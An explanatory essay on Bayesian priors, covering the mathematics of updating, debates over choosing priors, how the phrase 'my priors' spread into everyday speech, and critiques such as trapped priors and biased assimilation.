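# "My priors": how a term from Bayesian probability entered everyday speech

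## What is a prior, and how does evidence change it?

The phrase "my priors" comes from Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and specifies how they should change in response to evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject was published in 1763, after his death. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The prior is the credence before the person takes a particular piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. In conversation, "my priors" can now mean anything from a measured frequency to a hunch, but the technical term has an exact meaning, and most disputes about the looser usage depend on that meaning.

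### Bayes' rule in odds form

Most Bayesians accept two basic norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. Credences should obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. And when evidence arrives, a person should drop the possibilities it rules out and scale up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to 1. Bayes' theorem follows. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with P(H | E) standing for the probability of H given E:

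P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same equation holds for the negation of H. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), the awkward term, and leaves a rule simple enough for mental arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

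Suppose that 1% of a population has a disease, and that a test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it and 9% of those who do not. The prior odds that a person has the disease are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90% divided by 9%, or 10, so one positive result raises the odds to 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Many people expect a much higher figure, but most positive results come from healthy people. In a population of 10,000, 90 of the 100 sick people test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 healthy people.

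A second positive result of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 99, or about 50%, and a third raises the probability to about 91%. This assumes that the results are independent given the patient's true condition. If a harmless antibody sets off the test every time, repeating it on the same patient adds little, and the second likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

The 9% in this example is the posterior of the first step and the prior of the second. A credence is therefore a prior only relative to some evidence, at a given step in a calculation, which is why some purists object to the phrase "update my priors". The order of the steps makes no difference. Someone who learned both results at once would multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 100 and reach the same 50%.

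### Two ways for a prior to be strong

The disease is either present or absent, so one number was enough for its prior. A coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads, could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior is a distribution, a curve showing how credence is spread over the possible biases. The uniform prior is a flat curve, which gives equal credence to equal ranges of bias. Each toss raises the curve at the biases that made the result more probable, and the average bias under the new curve is the chance of heads on the next toss. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives a simple formula for this average when the prior is uniform. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This formula, the rule of succession, gives 1/2 before any tosses and 4/5, or 80%, after three heads in a row.

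Few people would react that way to a coin from their own pocket. Their prior is closer to Beta(50,50), which puts about 95% of the probability on biases between 40% and 60%. Under a Beta(a,b) prior, the chance of heads after M heads and N tails is (a + M)/(a + b + M + N). The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). With Beta(50,50), three heads raise the chance of heads to 53/103, about 51.5%, and it would take 150 heads in a row to raise it to 80%.

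The uniform prior and Beta(50,50) both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but Beta(50,50) is more concentrated around 50%. A listener who hears only "50%" cannot tell which prior the speaker holds. People can call a prior "strong" because it is concentrated or because it is close to 0 or 1. A credence of one in a million is strong in the second sense, since it takes six independent 10-to-1 results to raise it to even odds, yet each result still multiplies the odds by the full 10. When a prior is concentrated, the same evidence changes the odds less. Three heads multiply the odds of heads on the next toss by 4 under the uniform prior, but by only 1.06 under Beta(50,50).

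Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly 0, because zero odds stay at zero whatever finite ratio multiplies them. Nor can it change a prior of 1, which leaves 0 for the claim's negation. Some Bayesians therefore endorse a norm called regularity, which forbids a credence of 0 in anything logically possible. Continuous distributions make that norm hard to follow. Under the uniform prior, the credence that a coin's bias lies in some range equals the width of the range, so the credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, note that Laplace's rule likewise gives zero probability to the generalisation that every future case will be like the ones so far. After three heads, the chance that the next m tosses all land heads is 4/(4 + m), which approaches 0 as m grows. A reasoner who wants to be able to learn that a coin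 always lands heads has to give that exact possibility some credence at the start.

### Priors before one piece of evidence and before all of it

These priors were all based on earlier evidence. The 1% came from counting patients, and Beta(50,50) came from long experience with coins. Removing that evidence step by step leaves an "ultimate" prior, the credences suited to a reasoner who has observed nothing. Nobody has ever been in that position, but the blog post *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* explains that the ultimate prior still matters because it determines what a person should conclude from everything they observe later. Under some coherent ultimate priors, the evidence people actually have strongly indicates that John McCain won the 2008 US presidential election.

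Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped the online rationalist community, took this larger view in *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007). He describes an urn of ten red and white balls, drawn without replacement. Before the first draw, a person may well call the chance of red "fifty-fifty", but Yudkowsky insists that this 0.5 is not a prior. It fits at least three different beliefs about how the urn was filled, and a person would reach different conclusions from the same draws depending on which belief they started with.

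| Belief about the urn | First ball red | Second ball red, after a first red | First five balls all red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five red and five white | 1/2 | 4/9 | 1/252 |
| Unknown proportion, every proportion equally likely | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Each ball's colour settled by a separate fair coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/32 |

Drawing a red ball lowers the expectation of another in the top row, raises it in the middle row, and leaves it unchanged in the bottom row, however many balls are drawn. For Yudkowsky, the prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, of which there are 1,024 with ten balls. On the middle belief, the sequence red, white, white, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. The full table of probabilities contains both the starting expectation and how it changes with each later observation.

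The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in a comment under the post that 0.5 is a perfectly good prior probability for a single draw, and that statisticians would call Yudkowsky's larger object a model. The disagreement is mostly over the word "prior", which in standard usage can mean either the single number or the full distribution. But the urn example shows that two people who state the same number may have to revise it in opposite directions after the next observation.

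### What makes a prior reasonable?

Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior but places almost no limits on which prior to start with. Suppose a person has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The two basic norms alone do not settle whether that person should become more or less confident that the next raven will be black, because the answer also depends on the prior. Philosophers call the search for further norms the problem of the priors.

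Subjective Bayesians, among them Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, hold that any prior is permissible as long as it is coherent. The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent credences can commit a person to bets that together lose money whatever happens. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. The two bets cost $105 and exactly one pays out, so the bettor loses $5. Critics commonly object that requiring only coherence permits too much, including priors that would never let a person generalise from experience. Lopez-Wild, who is broadly sympathetic to the subjective view, raises a practical difficulty in *Testing for Priors*, which is that people often do not know which distribution represents their beliefs. A careful person faced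 with irregular coins of unfamiliar metal may have no distribution in mind, but could say which runs of heads and tails would surprise them. Lopez-Wild proposes building the prior from those judgements.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the subjective view left too much to personal opinion. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he made it a basic requirement that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. He wrote that probability as personal opinion "belongs to the field of psychology and has no place in applied statistics". His method was to express the available information as constraints, then choose the distribution that satisfies them while assuming as little else as possible. He defined this as the distribution with maximum entropy, a measure of spread.

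With no information except a list of possibilities, that recipe reduces to the older principle of indifference, which gives each possibility equal credence unless there is a reason not to. For a symmetrical die, this means a probability of 1/6 for each face, and hardly anyone objects. The principle runs into trouble with continuous quantities. Ronald Fisher (1922), a founder of modern statistics, called the uniform prior "extremely arbitrary" because it depends on the scale of measurement. For example, a coin's bias p could also be expressed as an angle θ, where sin θ = 2p − 1. A uniform prior on θ is equivalent to a Beta(½,½) prior on p. After three heads, that prior gives a probability of 87.5% for heads on the next toss, whereas a uniform prior on p gave 80%. Fisher proposed doing without priors and taking the value of p that makes the data most probable, which is the same on either scale.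 After three heads in three tosses, however, that value is 1, and few people would bet as if the coin were certain to land heads.

Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, notes that the later statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler read Bayes's own argument as immune to Fisher's objection. On Stigler's reading, Bayes was indifferent over the number of successes in a run of trials, which stays the same however one measures the bias. Jaynes admitted that maximum entropy alone leaves the problem of scale unsolved, and added a requirement that the prior keep its form when the units or coordinates change. This resolves some puzzles. For example, if a square's side is between 1 and 4 cm, indifference over length gives a 1/3 chance that it is under 2 cm, while indifference over area gives 1/5. Spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of either gives 1/2. Not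 every question necessarily has a natural symmetry, and many of the questions on which people now claim to have priors have no obvious one.

Gelman argued in a 2012 blog post that a prior is part of a model, like the assumptions about how the data arise, and need not be anyone's belief. For a person stepping on a bathroom scale accurate to 0.1 kg, a prior centred on 0 kg with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg works well enough, even though it assigns half its probability to negative masses. He judged a prior by whether, combined with the data, it leads to conclusions that conflict with other things people know.

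Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, give an example of a seemingly neutral prior that fails this test. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a uniform prior on the difference, which in effect treats very large differences as plausible, the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But the share of girls among births is stable at about 48.5%, and known influences shift it by around half a point or less. A prior that reflects this, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, shrinks the best estimate of the difference to 0.007 points.

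A model can also fail to fit the data it was built to explain. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a model of American voting in which income had the same effect in every state. Plots of the survey data showed that the model fitted badly, so the researchers let the effect vary and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut. Updating within the original model could not have revealed this, because the model let states differ in how Republican they leaned but assigned zero probability to any difference in the effect of income. Checking the model against the data from outside seems to be the most useful of the answers in practice, since it lets people criticise a prior without first agreeing on a theory of rational ignorance.

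### When different priors converge

A badly chosen prior matters less when there is a lot of data. If a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and exactly 70% of the tosses come up heads, then after 100 tosses the uniform prior gives a 69.6% probability of heads on the next toss, while Beta(50,50) gives 60%. After 1,000 tosses the figures are 70.0% and 68.2%, and after 10,000 they differ by about a fifth of a percentage point. Subjective Bayesians cite theorems about this kind of convergence when critics object that their approach allows any prior. Under certain conditions, according to these theorems, coherent people who share enough evidence should expect their opinions to merge.

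Evidence can be relied on to outweigh a prior only under certain conditions. The prior must not exclude the truth, since someone who is certain that a coin is fair will dismiss every run of heads as a fluke. The hypotheses must also predict different data. If two hypotheses give each observation the same probability, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay at their prior value. The same problem arises with rival hypotheses about AI. Partial versions of it are common in statistics. Gelman and colleagues describe models in which the data determine a combination of two quantities but not each quantity separately, so the prior still affects the answer however large the sample.

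People must also roughly agree on what the evidence would look like under each hypothesis. Replying to a commenter who expected learning to lead to the truth eventually, Yudkowsky argued that beliefs may fail to converge if people differ in their likelihoods as well as their starting credences. For example, two people might hear about the coin only through a friend. One trusts the friend, while the other thinks the friend reports "heads" whatever happens. A hundred reports of heads will greatly change what the first person believes about the coin, but won't change what the second believes.

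Some philosophers would use convergence to test the prior itself. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends "convergentist" Bayesianism, which judges a prior by whether its posteriors approach the truth as evidence accumulates. This test rules out dogmatic priors without requiring a uniquely correct one. The standing objection is that convergence may take too long. The uniform prior and Beta(50,50) both pass the test for any coin with a fixed bias, but after three heads their estimates of the chance of heads still differ by more than 28 percentage points.

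## How did the word enter everyday speech, and what do speakers mean by it?

"Prior" is a shortened form of the Latin phrase *a priori*. In 1713 Jakob Bernoulli used *a priori* for finding a probability from the construction of a device such as a die, without any experience of it, and *a posteriori* for finding one by counting outcomes. MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (P)* traces how the meaning then shifted. In 1830 Lubbock and Drinkwater-Bethune wrote of the "à priori probability" of a hypothesis, meaning its probability "antecedent to the observations under consideration". An a priori probability could now draw on earlier experience, as long as it came before the observations at hand. W. F. Donkin added "a posteriori probability" in 1851, and by 1866 Isaac Todhunter described both terms as "usual" in his algebra textbook. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys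 shortened them to "prior probability" and "posterior probability" in 1921.

Until the middle of the 20th century, statisticians called the method "inverse probability". *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (Fienberg, 2006) traces the first known appearance of "Bayesian" in print to Ronald Fisher, who used it in 1950 to distinguish his own approach from one he rejected. Leonard Savage's 1954 book, which did most to revive the approach, does not contain the word, but by the early 1960s both advocates and opponents were using it. Robert Schlaifer, an early advocate, applied Bayesian ideas to business decisions in a 1959 textbook. For *Essay on Bayes* (1999), W. Stanners searched a large library catalogue for books with "Bayes" or "Bayesian" in the title and found none from before 1960, 2 from the 1960s, 10 from the 1970s, 24 from the 1980s and 30 from the 1990s.

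### From blogs to newspapers

Two websites did much to spread the habit of talking about one's priors in ordinary argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006, and the community site LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. The sites' readers applied the language of probability to almost any question, including politics, diet and their own habits. Volunteers began a jargon list for newcomers to LessWrong in 2009 and reworked it in 2011. It defines priors as what a person updates from in Bayesian calculations, followed by "In practical terms, everything you think you know now." It also gives several meanings for "Bayesian", the loosest of which is "Good, well done reasoning in general".

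Economists, who already used priors in game theory, helped spread the phrase. Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, wrote in Bloomberg in 2019 that some stories cause him "to update my priors — that is, to rethink what I thought I knew". He evidently expected some readers to need the explanation. Wiktionary's entry for *update one's priors* quotes that sentence along with earlier ones from the New York Times in 2016 and from a film director in Forbes. On the economics site Econlib, a post titled *Update your priors* asked whether people really do revise their beliefs when new information arrives. By January 2022 The Atlantic could run the headline "Justice Reformers Need to Update Their Priors".

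During the pandemic, Siobhan Roberts (2020) told New York Times readers in *How to Think Like an Epidemiologist* that "Update your priors!" was a statistician's rejoinder and a good motto for the times. The article includes a Bayesian calculation. If 10% of a population has coronavirus antibodies, and a test detects 87.5% of those people while wrongly flagging 2.5% of the rest, a positive result is correct 79.5% of the time. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 35. But Roberts also writes that the World Health Organization "updated its priors" when it accepted that the virus could spread through the air. Nobody had published a probability for that, and the phrase there means that the organisation changed its position.

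The statistician David Spiegelhalter gave Roberts a practical version of the rule against priors of 0 and 1. He calls it Cromwell's law, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". A person who allows a small probability of being wrong can abandon a belief quickly when the evidence contradicts it.

In 2021 Debbie Duncan, a listener giving a commentary on the Californian public radio station KQED, described learning the phrase about a year earlier from an article. Duncan took it to mean "changing your beliefs based on observed evidence" and applied it to the changing advice on masks and to the discovery that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Duncan now uses the phrase after learning something new about "an issue or a person". This use is much less technical than revising an estimate of a reproduction number, but the core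 idea is the same.

It is hard to say how common the usage has become. Wiktionary labels the phrase "rationalist community", although many of its quotations come from general newspapers and magazines. In late 2026, Dictionary.com's American entry for *prior* did not include this sense. Its only noun senses were a type of monk, a type of magistrate and an earlier criminal conviction, and the British entry beside it added the statistical term. Merriam-Webster's recent examples for *prior* also concern criminal records. That sense appears as early as Raymond Chandler's *The Big Sleep* (1939), where a character has "a prior back in Indiana". A count of "priors" in newspapers would therefore include both beliefs and criminal convictions. No published count seems to separate them, so the evidence for the spread consists of individual examples.

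### Four everyday senses

Wiktionary's entry for *prior* defines the extended sense as a belief, supported by earlier evidence or experience, that a person can use to make inferences about the future. The quotations in that entry, and those for related phrases, cover a wider range of uses than the definition does.

| What the speaker means | Example | Plain substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Alex Shephard in the New Republic, on the 2022 US midterm elections: "The votes are in, and our priors are confirmed." | "the usual pattern" |
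| Default assumption | An investment fund's letter, 2022: "I'm checking each data point as it comes in against my priors." | "my working assumptions" |
| Current belief | Aaron Carroll in the New York Times, 2016, on whether a study of drinking should make him "update my priors" | "change my mind" |
| General outlook or bias | David Harsanyi in The Federalist, 2022, on documents from Twitter: "the evidence confirms all my priors" | "what I was already inclined to think" |

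When "priors" means base rates, a reader can check them against the record. Shephard went on to explain that the president's party always loses midterms, "and often badly at that", a claim anyone can test by counting past elections. But a base rate is only a starting point. In 2022 the Democrats, who held the presidency, lost the House narrowly and kept the Senate.

Nobody can check "all my priors" in the same way, because Harsanyi does not list them. He uses the word for a whole outlook on politics and the media. LessWrong has also used it this way. Its page on priors describes two political leaders with different beliefs about the role of government, and argues that neither can show his beliefs to be better without showing that they came from sources that track reality better. The test is sensible, but few people could apply it to their entire political outlook.

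People also attribute priors to others. In April 2020, researchers who had tested Santa Clara County residents for coronavirus antibodies estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the population had caught the virus. Their test had a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, and statisticians objected that the data allowed a much wider range, perhaps 0% to 5%. Andrew Gelman suggested treating the researchers as Bayesians and working backwards to the priors that would produce their conclusion, much as economists infer what people value from what they choose. Kevin Drum discussed this in *What's the Deal With Bayesian Statistics?* (Mother Jones, 2020), concluding that "prior" was "just a nicer word for 'bias'" and saying that Gelman acknowledged as much. But the passage Drum quoted doesn't go that far, since Gelman wrote there that the researchers had good reasons, from their own perspective, for what they already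 believed. Working backwards can show that someone started with a strong expectation, but not whether it came from evidence or prejudice.

Two stock phrases have the same ambiguity. "On priors" means "before looking at the details of this case". Someone who says that, on priors, a new restaurant will close within a few years is reasoning from restaurants in general, before considering details such as the chef. One reader of the blogger Richard Hanania tries to use the phrase only for claims he could express as rough probabilities if asked, and otherwise says "the stereotype in my head". "Strong priors" has exact technical meanings, but in conversation it often means only that the speaker is confident. Someone with strong priors against a new diet may have read about many failed trials or may simply dislike diets.

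### Can anyone update a prior?

Purists object to "update my priors" because, in the formal theory, an observation never changes a prior. When a positive test raises the credence that a patient has a disease from 1% to about 9%, the prior for that test is still 1%, and the clinic will start from 1% again with the next patient. Some purists want people to stop using the phrase.

The standard reply is that a posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, as the 9% would if the same patient took a second test. LessWrong's page includes both points, describing the phrase as "technically incorrect" but "often a convenient shorthand".

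The purists and the defenders are both right, because they mean different things by "prior." The purists mean what a person believes before seeing a particular piece of evidence, or before seeing any evidence at all. Another LessWrong page illustrates the second idea, the ultimate prior, with a baby that has not yet opened its eyes. Since such a prior already includes a response to every possible observation, no observation can revise it. The defenders use "my prior" for whatever credence they hold before the next update, and that credence changes as they update. Cowen and Duncan mean their beliefs in general. The technical objection does not apply to their usage, since everyone agrees that evidence should change beliefs.

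Another use of the phrase is close to literally correct. In *Bayes on the Brain* (2021), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, one commenter defended "update priors" as meaning that the answer to one problem becomes the starting point for a related one. The example was a report that two Covid vaccines had cut hospital admissions among people over 80 by more than 80%, which changed what the commenter expected of other vaccines before seeing any data on them. Similarly, if the clinic discovers that 3% of its patients have the disease, not 1%, it should start the next patient from 3%. Another commenter said that such talk is routine in cognitive neuroscience, where it distinguishes between two time scales. An animal searching a maze for food infers where the food is now. Over many searches it also gets better at searching, and only this slower change counts as updating its priors.

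People also revise their starting points without observing anything new, for example when they notice a hypothesis they had overlooked or realise that two of their beliefs conflict. An ideal Bayesian would never need to do this, because it would have considered everything at the outset. For real people, thinking harder can be a good reason to change a prior, even in the purists' sense.

The loose usage can lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor has already used the positive test to reach 9%, and tells a colleague that 9% is "my prior". If the colleague then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of that same test, the probability rises to about 50%. The word "prior" alone doesn't specify which evidence the number already includes, so "my prior before the test was 1%" is clearer.

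### "Prior" or "assumption"?

The writer Gurwinder made a separate complaint on Twitter, advising against obscure words where simple ones would do and giving "prior" for "assumption" as an example. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, replied in an essay that the two words differ. He argued that an assumption is something the speaker may not have thought about carefully, whereas a prior is something the speaker has "good reason to believe based on previous evidence". Since everyone needs some priors, he argued, a speaker who states one accepts that others may ask whether it is justified, and so the word "functions as an invitation to debate".

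He also admitted a less noble motive. Using the word tells readers that he has studied statistics, or has at least heard of Bayes' theorem, which gives them a reason to take his analysis seriously. "Your prior about me as a writer should in fact shift," he wrote. He wanted to encourage readers to learn some statistics and said he was willing to lose lazy ones, but even he thought "Bayesian prior" was too haughty.

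Gurwinder's answer removed much of the disagreement. He had objected to the obscure word only where the simple one would mean the same, and he agreed that "prior" sometimes means something different. On signalling, he said he did find Hanania intelligent, but for using clear words to say clever things.

Another reader objected more strongly, arguing that many people in rationalist circles use Bayesian language to dress up ordinary intuitions, including spite. The reader had seen someone in a rationalist chat group write of having "pretty irrational priors" without any apparent irony, and quoted a participant in a quarrel over a charity start-up whose sympathy for one side had fallen "by about 98%". The reader concluded that people who have studied the data on an empirical question may say "prior", and that everyone else should say "assumption", "gut feeling" or "intuition". A defender replied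 that a stated probability has a definite meaning, since someone who gives an event a 40% chance should be willing to pay up to 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it happens. That is a fair answer for events that people could later check, but no bet could settle whether someone's sympathy had fallen by 98%.

Hanania's own example shows how little the word "prior" conveys by itself. He compares having "a prior that every presidential election in the modern era will be close" with having the same assumption. "Prior" suggests that the belief rests on earlier evidence, but the sentence includes neither that evidence nor a probability. A writer could instead say that the popular-vote margin was under eight percentage points in every US presidential election from 2000 to 2024, so the next will probably be close. This is longer, but readers can check the evidence and argue about whether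 it supports the forecast. Hanania is right that "prior" and "assumption" have different connotations, but whether a speaker deserves the better one depends on the evidence they can give when asked.

### Does the vocabulary add anything?

Stanners had made a broader attack in 1999. He called the Bayesian vocabulary "vague and pretentious" and wondered whether it had started as "an elaborate way of avoiding writing 'let us assume'". His evidence was that people can do the calculations without it. One of his examples, from an encyclopaedia article on genetics, is a woman whose mother carried the gene for muscular dystrophy and who has two healthy sons. Before her sons are taken into account, she has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, and each son of a carrier has a 1/2 chance of having the disease. The article works through prior, conditional, joint and posterior probabilities to find her chance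 of being a carrier. Stanners prefers to picture a population of women whose mothers were carriers. Of every eight with two sons, on average four carry the gene, and one of those four has two healthy sons, as do all four non-carriers. So one in five of the women with two healthy sons is a carrier.

Stanners did not object to guesswork as long as people admitted to it. He suspected that the vocabulary let them avoid admitting it, as if "the mysterious Bayes somehow blessed" their guesses. Hanania's readers made a similar complaint a generation later. But the genetics example suggests why the terms survive. Two counsellors who disagree about the final probability of 1/5 may disagree about the woman's initial chance of carrying the gene or about how likely a carrier is to have healthy sons. The words "prior" and "likelihood" let them specify which, while "let us assume" could refer to either.

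A more recent critic, writing within the effective altruism movement, accepts the vocabulary but thinks the movement teaches too little of the mathematics behind it. Introductory material tends to stop at examples like the disease test, where the prior and the likelihood ratio are both known numbers. People then apply the same recipe to questions where neither is known, which the critic calls "pop-Bayes". Someone might guess a 1% prior that aliens exist, guess that UFO reports are ten times as likely if aliens exist as if they don't, and arrive at about 9%. The arithmetic is the same as for the disease test, but the figures for that test came from counting patients. Even for a coin of unknown bias, a single number is not enough, because the prior has to assign probabilities to the different possible biases.

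The critic illustrates what a single number can hide by imagining a cosmologist who has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that someone will shut down. When pressed for figures, he spreads his credence evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude. He gives 1% to the range between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% to the next range, and so on up to the range between 1/10 and 1. His median estimate is 10⁻⁵⁰, but a journalist takes the average and reports that he puts the chance at 1 in 230. About nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest of the hundred ranges.

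One reply to the critic is that the journalist calculated correctly. When betting on a single event that either happens or does not, only the average of the possible probabilities matters. On this view the fault lies in the cosmologist's prior. Putting 1% on a danger of at least one in ten is a substantial claim, even though the prior looks like ignorance. The average also depends on where he ended the range. Had he extended it down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the average would have been about 1 in 2,300. The reply seems right about the bet, but the critic still has a point that anyone who remembers only "1 in 230" lacks the information needed to update it properly.

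The usual defence of pop-Bayes is that rough numbers are better than none, because they show other people how confident speakers are and let speakers track their own accuracy. Some writers think the numbers are optional. Ian Leslie, in *How to think Bayes*, recommends simply asking whether a new piece of information should change one's mind a little, a lot or not at all. In his example, a friend's failure to answer a message is weak evidence that the friend is angry. The best support for using numbers comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which people who made rough probability estimates and regularly checked them against events did very well on geopolitical questions. However, those questions concerned the near future, and the forecasters put the probabilities for most of them between about 5% and 95%. The research offers much less support for a guess of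 1% about aliens, which no one is likely to be able to check.

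## When does appealing to a prior shield a belief from evidence?

A low prior is often a good reason to remain unconvinced. If a friend in a Californian suburb says she saw a coyote on the way to work, most people will believe her. If she says she saw a polar bear, they will suspect a mistake or a joke. In both cases the evidence is one friend's word, but coyotes are common in California and no wild polar bears live there.

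People may still doubt a claim after hearing the case for it because they thought the claim was improbable to begin with, or because they found the case weak. "My prior is low" expresses the first reason, and a person can say it while admitting that the evidence was good. A lack of good evidence counts against a claim only if such evidence would probably have appeared by now were the claim true. If a friend says that a polar bear has roamed a suburb for a week, the absence of tracks and photographs makes the story even less likely, because a real bear would have left tracks and been photographed.

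A low prior does not justify ignoring evidence. Suppose two people start with credences of 1% and 50% in a claim, and agree that some new evidence is 20 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first person's odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, and the second person's rise from 1:1 to 20:1, or about 95%. They still disagree, and both may be reasonable. But the first person cannot cite a low prior as a reason to stay at 1%. Someone who stays there must think that the evidence hardly favours the claim, and should defend that view directly.

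### Distrusting a surprising source

One common defence is that the source must be unreliable. This can be sound, because a surprising report is evidence about the source as well as the claim. Suppose the claim has a prior of 0.1%, and there is a 90% chance that the source is reliable, meaning that it is always right. If it is unreliable, it asserts the claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true.

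Out of a million such cases, the claim is true in 1,000. The source is reliable in 900 of those and asserts the claim in all of them. It is unreliable in the other 100 and asserts the claim in 50. In the 999,000 cases where the claim is false, a reliable source never asserts it, but an unreliable one does so in 49,950. The source therefore asserts the claim in 50,900 cases. The claim is true in 950 of these, or about 1.9%, and the source is reliable in 900, or about 1.8%. One report thus makes the claim about 19 times as likely as before, but lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 90% to 1.8%.

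The mistake is to assess the same report again, starting from the original prior of 0.1% but using the reduced trust of 1.8%. A source with so little credibility would assert the claim about 51% of the time if it were true and 49% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.04, and the probability of the claim stays at about 0.1%. The report has almost no effect because the reasoner has counted it twice, first to lower trust in the source and then, at that lower trust, to judge the claim.

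Repetition makes the error worse. Suppose the source checks ten times and asserts the claim each time, and that an unreliable source would guess afresh on every check. Ten matching guesses are unlikely, so a careful reasoner's credence in the claim should reach about 90%. Someone who makes the error after every report stays near 0.1% and trusts the source less each time.

### Trapped priors

In 2021 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described how a strong belief could survive almost any amount of ordinary experience, and called such a belief a trapped prior. In his account, the brain combines raw experience, such as signals from the tongue, with context, which includes expectations and information from the other senses. People are aware only of the resulting perception, which feels like raw experience. If someone dyes a white wine red, many drinkers say it tastes like red wine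 and do not notice that the colour has affected the taste.

Alexander applies this to phobias. Someone with a strong fear of dogs spends an hour in a room with a Rottweiler that sits calmly and wags its tail. The raw experience is reassuring, but the person expects danger so strongly that the hour is terrifying anyway. A whine sounds like a growl, and a playful jump looks like an attack. The person leaves with another memory of a terrifying dog and is more afraid of the next dog they meet. Alexander suggests that strong emotion makes this distortion more likely, because the brain may protect itself from unbearable experiences by relying less on the senses and more on expectation. This would explain why therapists start with pictures of dogs and move on to a caged puppy, so that each encounter feels safe enough to register as a good experience.

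He thinks political beliefs can work the same way. A voter who is sure that the other party is malicious may interpret each of its reasonable proposals as cover for something worse, and so distrust the party even more. During the pandemic, for example, some people took advice to wear masks as a sign that the advisers wanted an authoritarian state.

Several readers objected that, in correct Bayesian reasoning, a strong prior makes a belief move less but does not reverse the direction. If the Rottweiler was slightly less frightening than expected, the fear should shrink slightly.

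A response on LessWrong attributed the problem to double counting. It distinguished the belief that a particular dog is dangerous from the belief about what share of dogs are dangerous, and warned against using a conclusion about the first as evidence for the second. Suppose that 99 of the last 100 dogs someone met seemed dangerous, and that safe dogs are five times as likely as dangerous ones to wag their tails. When the next dog wags its tail, the odds that it is dangerous fall from 99:1 to about 20:1, or 95%. The estimated share of dangerous dogs should also fall, from 99% to 98.96%. But if the person simply records another dangerous dog, the tally becomes 100 out of 101 and the estimate rises to 99.01%, because they have counted a judgment that came largely from their old belief as new evidence for it.

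On this diagnosis, the fault lies in how a person updates rather than in the prior, so "trapped prior" is a slightly misleading name. The remedy is to remember what the dog did as well as what one concluded at the time. Someone who later meets many friendly dogs can then look back and decide that some of the earlier ones were probably friendly too.

Another reader suggested a different mechanism, in which people never consider the true hypothesis. Someone who can explain reports of polar bears only as mistakes will treat every new report as another mistake, so evidence for real bears never accumulates.

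Alexander's essay does not establish how common trapped priors are. One reader who admired it could not tell whether they were rare, moderately common or pervasive. Alexander thought that most of them would probably give way to overwhelming evidence. His argument that they are common in politics relied partly on a famous 1979 experiment, whose results look much less alarming in light of later research.

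### Does contrary evidence backfire?

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran that experiment at Stanford. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design and results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The psychologists selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from a survey of 151 undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not.

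The students gave higher ratings to the study that agreed with them, a pattern known as biased assimilation. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. By the end, supporters reported becoming more favourable to capital punishment, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents less favourable, by 1.7 points. When the students had seen only a study's results, both groups reported moving towards those results, but they moved apart after reading about the methods and the criticisms.

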